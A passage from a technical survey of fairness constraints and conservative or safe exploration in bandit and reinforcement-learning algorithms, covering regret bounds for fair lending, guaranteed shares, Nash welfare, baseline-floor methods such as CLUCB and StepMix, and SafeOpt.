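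A good KWIK learner can be turned into a good fair lender. The lender runs one KWIK learner for each category of applicants. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender picks an applicant at random. Otherwise it puts an interval of radius ε around each prediction and chains the intervals as before.

The reverse construction, which is more surprising, starts with any fair algorithm that has low regret. The algorithm chooses between an arm of unknown value and a second arm whose value the experimenter sets, first at 0, then at ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. A fair algorithm can favour an arm only if that arm is worth more than the other, so the setting at which its preference switches reveals the unknown value to within about ε. If it chooses evenly between the arms at two or more settings, at least one of those choices adds to its regret, and the experimenter records an "I don't know". Because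 the algorithm's regret is low, it can produce only a few such answers. A learner therefore needs reliable knowledge of the options it rejects, as well as those it chooses, to be fair and keep its regret low.

For some problems that knowledge is extremely hard to get. Suppose borrowers repay exactly when they have every attribute on a list that the lender doesn't know, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. An ordinary learner starts by assuming that all d candidate attributes are on the list. It lends to anyone who has every attribute still on its list, and picks at random if no applicant does. Whenever a random pick repays, the learner strikes off the attributes that this borrower lacks. Each such success removes at least one attribute, and Joseph and colleagues prove that the total regret is at most of order K²d.

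This learner is unfair because it favours an applicant it knows to be good over an equally good one it can't yet judge. A KWIK learner must be able to judge both. Suppose the true list contains all d attributes and applicants arrive in order of how many they have, starting with none. Every applicant defaults until one has the full set. Each time a new applicant arrives, the list might still consist of exactly that person's attributes, since everyone before lacked at least one of them. The learner must therefore answer "I don't know" 2^d − 1 times, once for each combination short of the full set. By the equivalence, a fair lender's worst-case regret is also of order 2^d. With 20 attributes and two categories of applicants, 2^d is about a million and K²d is 80.

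The gap is much smaller when rewards are linear in the applicant's features. The first fair algorithm for that case had regret of order T^(4/5)·K^(6/5)·d^(3/5). *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), a second paper by Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, lowers this to dK²√T by building intervals directly from least squares. With five features and ten categories, the bound becomes useful after about 250,000 rounds instead of 125 million, again ignoring constants.

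A continuous range of options is harder because neighbouring options have nearly equal rewards, so their confidence intervals chain together across the whole set. The learner can only choose at random from the entire set until it is certain which point is best, and then play that point. Joseph and colleagues show that the learner's regret depends on the gap between the best and second-best corners of the set, and can grow in proportion to T when the gap is zero.

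### Is the protection worth the price?

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, argue that the rule protects too little. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.8. The rule lets the learner choose the first arm every time, although the second would have done better in 40% of rounds. If the arms are groups of job candidates, an employer following the rule could never hire from a group that often has the best candidate. The rule also permits a random choice between a strong group and a much weaker one.

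"Calibrated Fairness in Bandits" proposes choosing each arm with the probability that it would give the best result in that round, which in this example means 60% and 40%. This earns 0.92 per round, compared with 1 from always choosing the better arm, and the loss continues even after the learner knows the arms. Until then, the learner cannot match these probabilities exactly, but the paper's algorithm keeps the total deviation over T rounds with K arms to order (KT)^(2/3).

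Gajane, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in their *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning*, list two further objections to the rule: it does nothing about past injustice or biased data, and it assumes that an applicant's file accurately reveals their true quality. Kannan, Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Incentives for Myopic Agents*, which shares three authors with the original paper, had already conceded that the rule lets a learner favour one group if historical disadvantage has lowered the other group's expected reward in every circumstance.

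Joseph and colleagues reply that they intended the rule as a minimum requirement for fairness. It forbids favouring the worse option but doesn't require favouring the better one. A weak requirement makes their lower bounds stronger, because the bounds also apply to any stricter rule. They also insist that people be protected throughout learning, because learning may take years or never end. UCB treats people unfairly in a shrinking fraction of rounds, but the number of people who lose out to someone less qualified can still become large. And if a rule allowed a small fraction of unfair rounds, the people treated unfairly might all belong to a small minority.

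Kannan and colleagues show what this strictness can cost a platform such as Airbnb, which can't tell hosts whom to accept but can pay them to choose fairly. If the platform sees everything the hosts see, it can keep every round fair with subsidies of order √(K³T). If it sees only whom they chose, and there are three or more arms, it must pay an amount proportional to T. If it tolerates about K² unfair rounds, the cost falls to order √(K³T) again.

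The reply is a good defence of the lower bounds, because it is important that even so modest a rule can delay learning for K³ rounds. The rule is harder to defend as a standard for a real lender. It restricts the lender most while the lender still knows little about the groups. Once the lender knows the averages, a group whose average is only slightly worse may never get another loan.

### Guaranteed shares pay for information

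A minimum share prevents that exclusion directly. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, take their example from a US government lawsuit that accused Facebook of discrimination in housing advertisements. If an advertisement is more profitable when men see it, an algorithm may stop showing it to women. Their rule sets a share rᵢ, below 1/K, for each arm i in advance, and the arm must have received at least rᵢ·t plays, rounded down, after every round t. This guarantees each arm a minimum number of plays, whereas proportionality and envy-freeness protect the value each person receives.

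Their method, Fair-Learn, can be added to any bandit algorithm. Before each round, it computes how far each arm has fallen behind its quota. If any arm is behind by more than a chosen tolerance, which may be zero, it plays the one furthest behind. Otherwise the ordinary algorithm chooses. With zero tolerance, no arm ever falls a full play behind its quota, because each shortfall grows by less than 1/K per round and Fair-Learn always reduces the largest one.

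The forced plays also provide data. To discard an arm that is Δᵢ worse than the best, UCB needs at most about 8·ln T/Δᵢ² plays of it. The quota provides rᵢT plays, which grows faster than ln T, so once T is large enough, the forced plays alone give the learner all the information it needs.

For example, suppose two audiences click on an advertisement with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and each must receive at least 5% of the displays. Over a million rounds, UCB needs at most about 11,000 displays to the second audience, but the quota requires 50,000. The best policy that meets the quota must also make those 50,000 displays, so they add no regret relative to that policy. Patil and colleagues prove that the remaining regret is at most (1 + π²/3) times the sum of the gaps Δᵢ. Here that bound is less than half a click for any horizon beyond about 195,000 rounds.

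The regret is constant partly because of how it is counted. Compared with always choosing the better audience, the quota loses 50,000 × 0.1 = 5,000 clicks, whereas UCB without a quota would lose at most about 1,100. Ordinary regret therefore grows in proportion to T, and the learner gets fewer clicks in total than it would without the rule. Over a million rounds, a share of 0.1% would force only 1,000 displays, probably fewer than UCB would make by itself, so it would lose almost no clicks.

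When Zonlex falls back on its old page, it learns nothing about the alternatives. A guaranteed share sends some of the forced plays to every arm, as the randomised baseline of Müller and colleagues does, so the learner still learns about all of them.

If the guarantee concerns revenue instead of plays, the learner no longer knows how many plays each arm needs. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when each arm's revenue is summed across contexts. Some of its algorithms optimistically put performance first, while others pessimistically enforce the guarantee. The paper bounds the regret and the breaches of the guarantee.

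### When shares help to find the best arm

Sometimes the learner doesn't need to earn anything while it learns, and only wants to name the best arm with an error probability of at most δ, using as few samples as possible. Russo and Vannella (2024), in *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, ask how guaranteed shares affect this task. If wₐ is the fraction of samples that arm a receives, a* the best arm and Δₐ the gap between them, the number of samples required is proportional to

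the maximum, over all arms a other than a*, of (1/wₐ + 1/w_{a*})/Δₐ².

The two terms in brackets measure the noise in comparing arm a with the best arm, and the hardest comparison determines the total. Without guaranteed shares, the learner can choose the fractions wₐ that make this maximum smallest. Shares restrict that choice by requiring each wₐ to be at least pₐ, so in theory the required number can stay the same or rise, but not fall.

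Russo and Vannella prove that the ratio of the two sample numbers is at most of order

min{1/(1 − p_sum), 1/(K·p_min)},

where p_sum is the sum of the guaranteed shares and p_min is the smallest positive one. The first term has a simple explanation. The learner is free to use a fraction 1 − p_sum of its samples as it likes. If it divides them in the ideal proportions, it collects the ideal data at that fraction of the normal speed. Reserving half of all samples therefore at most doubles the time.

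The second term reflects the value of the guaranteed samples. If ten arms are each guaranteed 9% of the samples, only 10% are free, so the first term is 10, but the second is only about 1.1. The phrase "of order" leaves out a factor that depends on the gaps and can be large. If one rival is close to the best arm and eight are far behind, an unrestricted learner gives almost half its samples to each of the top two. A learner that must give each arm a tenth needs about five times as many samples, although the second term equals 1.

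Russo and Vannella tested two kinds of instance. In "agonistic" instances, the guaranteed shares resemble the ideal proportions. In "antagonistic" instances, the shares are nearly the reverse of the ideal, so most of the reserved samples go to arms that need few. The following averages come from 100 runs with ten arms, 90% of the samples reserved and an error probability of 0.1%. The wireless test simulates a base station that serves one of ten users at a time.

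| Problem | Samples without shares | Agonistic shares | Antagonistic shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rewards | 628 | 508 | 2,040 |
| Wireless scheduling | 271 | 359 | 899 |

Antagonistic shares roughly tripled the number of samples, well below the tenfold increase that the first term allows. In the synthetic problem, agonistic shares reduced the number by about a fifth. The theory rules out such a gain only in the limit of very small error probabilities. With a few hundred samples, forced plays probably help by correcting a learner that has dismissed a good arm after a few unlucky results. But in the wireless simulation, even agonistic shares raised the number by a third, so only synthetic problems provide evidence of faster identification.

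### Fairness as part of the objective

Another line of work sets no floor and changes what the learner tries to maximise. Barman, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits*, treat each round as a different person, such as a patient in a clinical trial. They replace the average of the expected rewards with the geometric mean, which economists call Nash social welfare. Nash regret is

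μ* − (E[μ(a₁)] · E[μ(a₂)] · … · E[μ(a_T)])^(1/T),

where E denotes the expectation over the learner's random choices and the noise in earlier results. The formula gives a loss per round, so ordinary regret must be divided by T for comparison. Low values pull the geometric mean down: two patients who can expect 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3.

Plain UCB can fail badly under this measure. Suppose one treatment has an average outcome of 1 and the other has an average of (2e)^(−T), which is almost zero. If UCB is certain to give one particular patient the second treatment, the geometric mean over all T patients is at most 1/(2e), or about 0.18, however well the others do. If a coin toss chose that patient's treatment instead, the patient's expected outcome would be at least 0.5.

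The algorithm in *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) therefore starts by repeatedly going through all the arms in random order until the data show clearly enough that one of them has a positive average. It then switches to ordinary UCB. Its Nash regret is of order √(K·log K·log T/T), the same rate as ordinary regret per round apart from logarithmic factors.

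They also treat a whole family of measures, the p-means, in which the welfare of T people is

((1/T) × the sum over all rounds of E[μ(aₜ)]^p)^(1/p).

The exponent p is unrelated to the guaranteed shares above. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, in the limit p = 0 it gives the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the expected reward of the worst-off person. For negative p, the bound on regret is of order max{1, |p|}·K^((|p|+1)/2)/√T, up to logarithms. With ten arms, the bound becomes useful after about 100 rounds at p = −1 and about 1.6 million at p = −4. Sarkar and colleagues call this "no free fairness", though they have not proved that such rapid growth is unavoidable. In the extreme case, where only the worst-off person counts, some permanent loss is clearly unavoidable, because nobody knows which treatment is best when the first patient arrives.

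Individual patients get only modest protection. During the random phase, each patient's expected reward is at least μ*/K, which with ten treatments is a tenth of the best. This is an average over the random draw, so a particular patient may still get the worst treatment. The objective also falls only slightly when a small group does badly. If 1,000 patients out of a million can expect only a tenth of the best reward and all others get the best, the geometric mean falls by 0.23%, compared with 0.09% for the ordinary average.

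Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, objects that a patient population goes through only one sequence of treatments, so a measure should not average each round over hypothetical repetitions. He instead takes the geometric mean of the treatments' average rewards along the actual sequence, and obtains the same √(K/T) rate up to logarithmic factors. Every arm must have a positive average reward, since playing an arm with a zero average even once makes the geometric mean zero. Even this stricter measure does not guarantee each patient a minimum. If one patient in a million receives a treatment with an average reward of 0.001 and everyone else receives one with an average of 1, the geometric mean falls by less than a thousandth of a per cent.

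## 2017 to 2026: Surplus rules for contexts, preferences and long-horizon policies

Conservative UCB compares a handful of fixed pages, but most companies show different things to different visitors. A news site, for example, has some information about each reader, and the best story depends on the reader. Its baseline is therefore a policy, a rule that picks a story for each reader, and the policy's reward varies from round to round. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the surplus rule to this problem.

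### One worst case for the whole account

Their model is the linear bandit, except that the d features of each option may depend on the visitor. The company knows from its records what the baseline policy earns on average for each visitor. The cumulative floor is (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned from the same visitors.

Their algorithm, CLUCB, does the following in each round.

1. It finds the option with the highest plausible reward, as an ordinary optimistic learner would.
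2. It adds the feature vector of this option to those of all the options it has chosen optimistically before. Call the sum z.
3. It finds the parameter in the confidence set that makes the total reward ⟨z, θ⟩ smallest.
4. It adds the known rewards from past baseline rounds. If the result meets the floor, it plays the option. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

Conservative UCB adds up a separate worst case for every arm, whereas step 3 uses the single parameter value that is worst for the whole history. Suppose Zonlex knows the effect of its headline exactly but the effect θ₂ of pictures only to within 1. It has shown the pages (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) a hundred times each. If the plays are judged separately, each might have earned 0.1 less than estimated, which adds up to 20 over the 200 plays. But any value of θ₂ that lowers one page's reward raises the other's by the same amount. The vectors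 of all the plays add up to (200, 0), so the total doesn't depend on θ₂ and has no uncertainty.

### Why the baseline rounds stop

CLUCB's regret has two parts. In the rounds where it plays optimistically, its total regret is at most that of the ordinary linear algorithm, which is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. In each of the n rounds where it follows the baseline, it loses at most Δ_h, the largest gap between the best option and the baseline for any visitor. It remains to bound n.

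As for Conservative UCB, the proof looks at the last baseline round. Suppose the learner has made m optimistic choices by then. Let r be the lowest expected reward of the baseline for any visitor and Δ_l its smallest gap to the best option. Optimistic choices earn as much as the best options except for errors that add up to about d√m. The safety test can therefore fail only if

αr·n ≤ C·d√m − (Δ_l + αr)·m,

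where C stands for constants and logarithms. The left side is what the baseline rounds have saved. The right side peaks and then falls, like the debt of the best arm in Conservative UCB, and never exceeds C²d²/(4(Δ_l + αr)). Dividing by αr bounds n, and the floor adds regret of order

d²Δ_h/(αr(αr + Δ_l)).

(The theorem that bounds n omits the division by αr, but its proof includes it.) The horizon T does not appear, because the penalty depends on how much the learner has explored by the time its debt peaks, whereas Conservative UCB's penalty grew like log T. But the logarithms hidden in C include the failure probability δ. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* points out that theorists usually set δ to 1/T, which brings log T back.

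Contexts can also raise the bound on the loss caused by the floor. With a single baseline arm, Δ_l and Δ_h are the same number, and the fraction Δ/(αr(αr + Δ)) never exceeds 1/(αr). With contexts, a baseline policy may be perfect for some visitors and poor for others. Δ_l is then 0, and the bound becomes d²Δ_h/(αr)². For r = 0.5, Δ_h = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the factor that multiplies d² is 4,000, compared with about 190 for a baseline that is always 0.1 short of the best choice. The bound is larger because it must cover a learner that loses reward relative to the baseline on visitors for whom the baseline was already ideal, and makes up the loss on visitors for whom the baseline is bad.

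Kazerouni and colleagues simulated 100 options with four features each, using the tenth-best option as the baseline. Over 1,000 runs, CLUCB never fell below the floor, while the ordinary algorithm did so in many of the first 1,000 rounds, especially when α was small. They also give a version for a company that does not know its baseline's reward. This version compares a pessimistic estimate of the learner's rewards with an optimistic estimate of the baseline's. Its penalty is of order d²Δ_h/(αr)², even if the baseline is never the best choice.

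### Much of the price is the price of proof

Garcelon and colleagues simulated Conservative UCB with an oracle that showed exactly whether a trial would break the floor. Regret fell almost to that of UCB without a floor. In their simulation, the floor itself hardly restricted exploration, and most of the extra regret came from the learner's inability to prove that a trial was safe.

Their algorithm, CLUCB2, therefore changes how the learner values its past choices. CLUCB uses its estimate of θ to calculate what those choices earned, even though it saw the rewards. CLUCB2 adds up the observed rewards and subtracts an allowance for luck. Over n rounds, the allowance is about √n regardless of the number of features, d, whereas the uncertainty in CLUCB's estimate is about √(dn). With 35 features, the allowance is about six times smaller, ignoring constants. The learner still needs the worst plausible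 θ to judge the next option, because it hasn't seen that option's reward.

CLUCB2 also checks every option against the safety test before it falls back on the baseline. Among the options that pass, it picks the one with the highest plausible reward, provided that this is higher than the baseline's. The learner can then gain information in a round that CLUCB would have spent on the baseline.

To test these changes, Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 random problems with ten arms and reported the one in which their method helped least. At α = 0.05 and over a million rounds, the new accounting alone cut the regret of Conservative UCB by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and both together by 51%. In a linear problem with 100 features, the choice rule alone produced the whole 38% gain and matched the oracle. In a simulation of a website learning a new user's taste, based on real joke ratings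 and with α = 0.01, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB. The theory does not show these improvements, because CLUCB2's penalty is still of order d²Δ_h/(αr)².

The same paper analyses what a learner gains if the manager checks only periodically. Between checks, the learner can fall below the floor as long as playing the baseline for the remaining rounds would make up the shortfall before the next check. If Zonlex's manager checks every 1,000 visitors, the learner can fall about 50 below the floor at the start of each period, because 1,000 rounds of the old page would make up 0.05 each. If the checks are far enough apart, the term that the floor adds to the regret bound disappears. If the manager may check without warning, the learner must again meet the floor in every round.

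### A floor on the money received

All these rules protect expected rewards, but a start-up that has to repay a loan needs actual revenue. "A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems" therefore puts the floor on the rewards the learner receives.

Meeting a floor on expected reward doesn't guarantee meeting the same floor on realised reward, or the reverse. Suppose the old page averages 0.5 clicks per visitor and the floor is 90% of its expected total, which is 4.5 clicks after ten visitors. A new page with a click rate of 0.6 has an expected total of 6, so it meets the expected floor, but it may get only four clicks and break the realised one. A page with a click rate of 0.4 may get six clicks and meet the realised floor, although its expected total is only 4.

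The floor on realised reward is easier to check. The paper's method, GenCB, needs no confidence intervals for safety. It adds up the reward received so far and makes the next trial if that total would still meet the floor even if the trial gave no reward. This guarantee holds with certainty, whereas CLUCB's can fail with probability δ. It assumes that no reward is negative and that the baseline's reward is a known fixed amount, or at least lies within a known positive range.

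With K arms, GenCB's fixed penalty is of order HΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)), times a squared logarithm of the problem's parameters. Here Δ₀ is the gap between the baseline and the best arm, and H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the other arms. An alternative only 0.001 worse than the best arm adds 1,000 to H, so over a moderate horizon GenCB's bound can be much worse than Conservative UCB's, which limits every arm's contribution to the same maximum.

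The paper also considers investors who care about variability, and sets the floor on a weighted average reward minus the variance. This makes the budget harder to build up, because switching between options with different averages adds variance. The guarantee requires α times the baseline's value to exceed 2, so that a round of the baseline always increases the budget.

### Wrapping any learner

GenCB treats an ordinary bandit algorithm as a black box, running it when the surplus is large enough and pausing it otherwise. Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a general reduction that calculates the necessary budget from the ordinary algorithm's regret.

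In Zonlex's running example, there are four alternatives, the baseline has a mean reward of 0.5, the best page has 0.6, and α = 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an ordinary learner has regret √(4m) = 2√m after m rounds of its own. Its total reward is then at least 0.6m − 2√m, while the floor for those rounds is 0.45m. Its shortfall is therefore at most 2√m − 0.15m, which peaks at about 6.7 after 44 rounds and then falls. Each baseline round adds a surplus of 0.05, so about 133 baseline rounds cover the largest shortfall, and each loses 0.1 relative to the best page. BudgetFirst, which ignores the learner's gains, needed 4,000 baseline rounds for a horizon of 10,000.

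In general, if the ordinary regret is √(Cm), the floor adds regret of order

CΔ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)).

C is K for K separate arms and d² for linear rewards. A better ordinary algorithm has a smaller C, so it needs a smaller budget.

The same calculation turns a lower bound for the ordinary problem into one for the conservative problem, without a new proof for each kind of reward. If no algorithm can guarantee regret below 2√m, then for any learner there is some problem in which it falls about 6.7 behind the floor after 44 rounds of exploration. The learner must have saved that much beforehand, which takes about 133 baseline rounds. The budget is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, up to constants and logarithms.

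### When actions change the situation

In reinforcement learning, an action affects both the immediate reward and the learner's next state. A shop that orders too little stock this month may have nothing to sell next month. The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, first consider the strictest possible floor, under which the learner's realised total must always be at least 1 − α times the baseline's realised total. No algorithm can guarantee this, because even the best policy may have a run of unlucky demand while the baseline would have had a lucky one. An allowance for luck would have to grow like √t, so the floor would keep loosening. GenCB avoided this problem because its baseline gave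 a known reward and was available on the same terms in every round.

The learner can't check whether it meets a floor on the algorithm's expected reward, because that expectation averages over every way the learning process might have gone and the learner sees only one. Garcelon and colleagues therefore take the sequence of policies the learner chose as given and require the expected reward of that sequence to meet the floor. Under this rule, the learner can violate the floor by choosing poor policies, but not through bad luck in the rewards alone.

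This works best when the task consists of separate episodes of H steps that all start in the same state. Each policy has a value, its expected reward per episode, and the values of the chosen policies add up just as arm averages do. The conservative version of UCB-VI, a standard optimistic algorithm, must evaluate a new policy before running it, working backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it adds the reward to the estimated value of the next state and subtracts a margin for uncertainty. The result at the first step is a pessimistic estimate of the policy's value.

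For example, suppose the first action of a policy has led to a state worth 1 in eight of ten attempts and to a state worth 0 in the other two, so its estimated value is 0.8. With a margin of 0.3, the optimistic value is capped at 1, the highest possible, so the learner would try the policy. When it checks the account, the learner subtracts the margin and credits the policy with only 0.5. If the account cannot cover the shortfall between 0.5 and the floor, the learner runs the baseline for that episode. The number of such episodes grows only like log T.

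A task that never restarts is harder because a bad experiment may leave the learner in a state from which even the baseline earns little, so returning to the baseline does not immediately add to the budget. Garcelon and colleagues bound the number of baseline steps in this case at about √T/α, whereas the bandit bounds are constant or logarithmic. Their bound also depends on the longest time any policy might take to get from one state to another, which can be far longer than a sensible policy needs. They leave open whether this dependence is unavoidable.

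The simulated shop had room for six items, and its baseline ordering rule earned 0.565 per month, against 0.603 for the best rule. Over 70,000 months, the conservative algorithm never fell below the floor at any value of α tested. The ordinary algorithm often fell below it in the first 15,000 months when α was small.

### When every episode must meet the floor

In reinforcement learning, the counterpart of a per-round floor is a floor on every episode, such as each attempt by a robot learning to walk. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the policy used in each episode to have a value of at least γ. The learner starts with a baseline policy whose value exceeds γ by κ. It cannot carry surplus over from earlier episodes, so it has to explore a little in each one.

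Their algorithm, StepMix, builds a sequence of policies between the baseline and the optimistic policy. Policy h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. StepMix computes a pessimistic value for each policy and finds the smallest h for which this value is at least the floor γ. Policy h − 1 falls below the floor and differs from policy h only at step h. StepMix randomises between the two at that step, with probabilities that bring the pessimistic value exactly to γ. If there is too little data for even the baseline's pessimistic value to reach γ, StepMix runs the baseline.

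A simpler version, EpsMix, tosses a weighted coin before each episode and runs either the optimistic policy or the baseline throughout. It meets the floor only on average over the coin toss, so the robot may spend a whole episode on a policy below the floor. That average guarantee is weak protection if falls do permanent damage.

EpsMix makes it easy to see how long the mixing lasts. If the optimistic policy's pessimistic value is w below the baseline's, the learner can run it with probability about κ/w. The uncertainty about that policy is at least w, so each episode resolves uncertainty of at least κ on average. With S states and A actions, N episodes can contain a total uncertainty of only about √(H³SAN). The mixing must therefore end after about H³SA/κ² episodes. The baseline's value is Δ₀ below the best, and Li and colleagues prove for both algorithms that the floor adds regret of order

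H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ).

The main term, √(H³SAK) for K episodes, is the same as without a floor. By contrast, algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes, where the limit may be on something other than reward, have bounds that multiply the main term by 1/κ.

For a floor on the running total, Yang and colleagues' reduction gives a penalty of H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)), which is also a lower bound for the stricter problem of protecting every episode. Li and colleagues say their result matches this bound up to a constant, which is true if κ is at least comparable to Δ₀. Under a strict floor, κ can be much smaller than Δ₀. The ratio of 1/κ² to 1/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) is 1 + Δ₀/κ, which is 11 when Δ₀ is 0.1 and κ is 0.01. It is unclear whether protecting every episode really requires a penalty that much larger.

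They also show that if the company has no written baseline policy, only records of past operation, an offline method can extract a policy from about H⁵SA/κ² recorded episodes. For a task with five states, five actions and three steps, they used 5,000 and 8,000 episodes. Both algorithms then learned about as well as with an explicit baseline. All the tests are of this size, so they provide little evidence of how the algorithms would perform on an actual robot.

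### Beyond linear rewards and numerical scores

Kazerouni and colleagues' method needs rewards to be linear in the features, because its confidence set is an ellipsoid of linear parameters. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee removed this requirement in *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (2025). Their learner predicts costs with any regression method, such as a neural network, whose total squared error has a known limit. If that limit is E after m rounds, the sum of the predictions is within √(mE) of the true sum, so the learner can check a floor on the running total even if the accuracy of any single prediction is unknown.

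In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, the same three researchers (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) then study a system that shows a user two items, such as two answers from a language model, and observes only which one the user prefers, with no scores. Each item has a hidden utility, and the probability that it wins depends on the difference between the two utilities.

CLUCB's safety test fails here because the learner can't infer the overall level of utility from comparisons. If every utility rose by 10, users would make the same choices. More generally, the learner may never be able to estimate some component that all the items share. A pessimistic estimate of total utility then never tightens, so the learner keeps falling back on the baseline. Deb and colleagues construct a two-feature problem in which this causes regret proportional to T, even though the learner knows the baseline's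 utilities exactly.

They solve this by scoring each item by its probability of beating the best item available. The best item scores exactly 1/2 against itself, which gives the learner a fixed reference point without estimating any utility. If a pair's average utility is at most c below the best item's, the better item of the pair scores at least 1/2 − c/4. The floor requires the running total of these better scores to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total.

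The fallback must also change, because comparing the baseline with itself gives the learner no information. Only the better item in each pair counts toward the floor, so any pair that includes the baseline is safe. MaxInP-BC therefore pairs the baseline with the item whose comparison against it is most uncertain. This comparison has at least half the uncertainty of the pair the learner wanted to show, so learning continues during fallback. However, the floor does not prevent users from seeing one terrible item in every pair.

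For a fixed range of utilities, the regret is of order d√T plus a penalty of order d²Δ_h/α², where Δ_h is now a gap in utility. The penalty grows with the range because comparisons between very unequal items provide little information. If the best item would beat the worst 99.3% of the time, the penalty is multiplied by about 22,600.

Deb and colleagues ran simulations of 10,000 rounds on 50 problems and measured the average safety ratio, which is the learner's total score divided by the baseline's. The last column compares each learner's regret with that of the corresponding learner without a floor.

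| Utilities | Ratio required | Lowest ratio without a floor | Lowest ratio with the floor | Regret with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, α = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.991 | 1.39 times |
| General, α = 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.862 | 1.014 | 2.69 times |

The learners without a floor were below the required ratio for roughly the first 100 and 190 rounds. The conservative learners, on average, left most of their allowance unused, so a tighter test might lower their regret. Always showing the baseline would have produced about 3.5 times as much regret as the conservative learner in the linear case and 2.5 times as much in the general case. These results do not test the theorems directly, because the researchers shrank the confidence widths to get good performance. For linear utilities, the conservative learner used a twentieth of the width in the proof.

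### Random and hostile worlds with one algorithm

Hu and colleagues obtain their logarithmic loss to the baseline with DUET, an algorithm that works whether rewards come from a fixed distribution or from an adversary. It mixes the baseline with a learner, starting in equal parts, and applies two tests after each round. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds its current budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with a smaller share for the learner. If the baseline has done much worse than the best fixed choice while the learner has stayed within budget, DUET doubles the learner's share. As in Phased Aggression, the gain that triggers each increase in the learner's share offsets the larger risk that follows.

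Suppose the baseline plays every arm at least a tenth of the time. Over a million rounds, DUET's expected loss to the baseline is at most 56, whereas a floor with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5 permits a loss of 50,000. The guarantee on learning is much weaker. Against an adversary, the bound on regret to the best arm is of order √(T/p) times the cube of a logarithm, where p is the smallest probability with which the baseline plays any arm. With five arms and a million rounds, this is about a hundred million before constants, which is not useful because no learner can lose more than a million. With random rewards and a clear best arm, the bound grows only like a power of log T, but it is still too large to be useful over a million rounds.

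### The prices compared

The following table gives upper bounds, leaving out constants and most logarithms. For episodic tasks, κ is the loss permitted per episode, which equals α times the baseline's value under a fractional floor. Because these are upper bounds, they don't rank the algorithms. For example, CLUCB2 has a worse bound than CLUCB but did better in every experiment reported above.

| Setting | Floor | Extra regret | Growth as α shrinks |
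|---|---|---|---|
| Separate arms (Wu and colleagues) | Expected running total | K·log T/(αμ₀) | 1/α |
| Linear rewards with contexts, CLUCB (Kazerouni and colleagues) | Expected running total | d²Δ_h/(αr(αr + Δ_l)) | 1/α; 1/α² if the baseline is sometimes the best choice |
| The same, CLUCB2 (Garcelon and colleagues) | Expected running total | d²Δ_h/(αr)² | 1/α² |
| Linear rewards, fixed baseline (*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*) | Realised running total | d²Δ₀/(αμ₀(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) | 1/α |
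| Episodes (Yang and colleagues) | Expected running total | H³SAΔ₀/(κ(κ + Δ₀)) | 1/α |
| Task without restarts (Garcelon and colleagues) | Expected running total of the chosen policies | √T/α + 1/α², times factors for the size of the task | 1/α in the part that grows with T |
| Episodes (Li and colleagues) | Expected reward of every episode | H³SAΔ₀(1/κ² + S/κ) | 1/α² |
| Pairwise preferences, linear utilities (Deb and colleagues) | Running total of preference scores | d²Δ_h/α² | 1/α² |
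| Random or adversarial rewards (Hu and colleagues) | Expected total within order log T of the baseline | Adversarial regret rises from √T to √(T/p)·log³T | No α |

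## 2019 to 2020: A floor under every single action

A learner under a per-round floor cannot use a surplus from earlier rounds to offset an action that falls below the floor, so it must get all of its information from actions that each meet the floor on their own.

### Growing a safe region from one known point

An early solution assumes smoothness, meaning that similar actions have similar effects. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) is motivated by the example of doctors choosing among many patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Some patterns are painful, and nobody knows beforehand which ones. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, starts with at least one pattern known to be safe and a known limit on how fast the result can change as the pattern changes.

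Suppose the current setting scores 0.50 for comfort, the floor is 0.45, and comfort changes by at most 0.1 per volt. Every setting within 0.5 volts of the current one must then be safe. If the learner knows only that the current setting scores at least 0.48, the safe distance shrinks to 0.3 volts. Testing a setting near the edge may show that it scores 0.52, and the safe region then extends 0.7 volts beyond it.

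SafeOpt predicts how untried settings will perform with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses nearby results to give each setting an estimate and a margin of error. In each round, it tests the setting with the widest margin of error among the safe settings that might be the best and those where a good result would enlarge the safe region.

A strict floor slows this process because it leaves less slack at the starting setting. With half the slack, each step outward can be only half as long, and the learner must measure comfort twice as accurately before taking it, which needs about four times as many trials. Covering a given distance therefore takes about eight times as many trials until the learner reaches settings with more slack.

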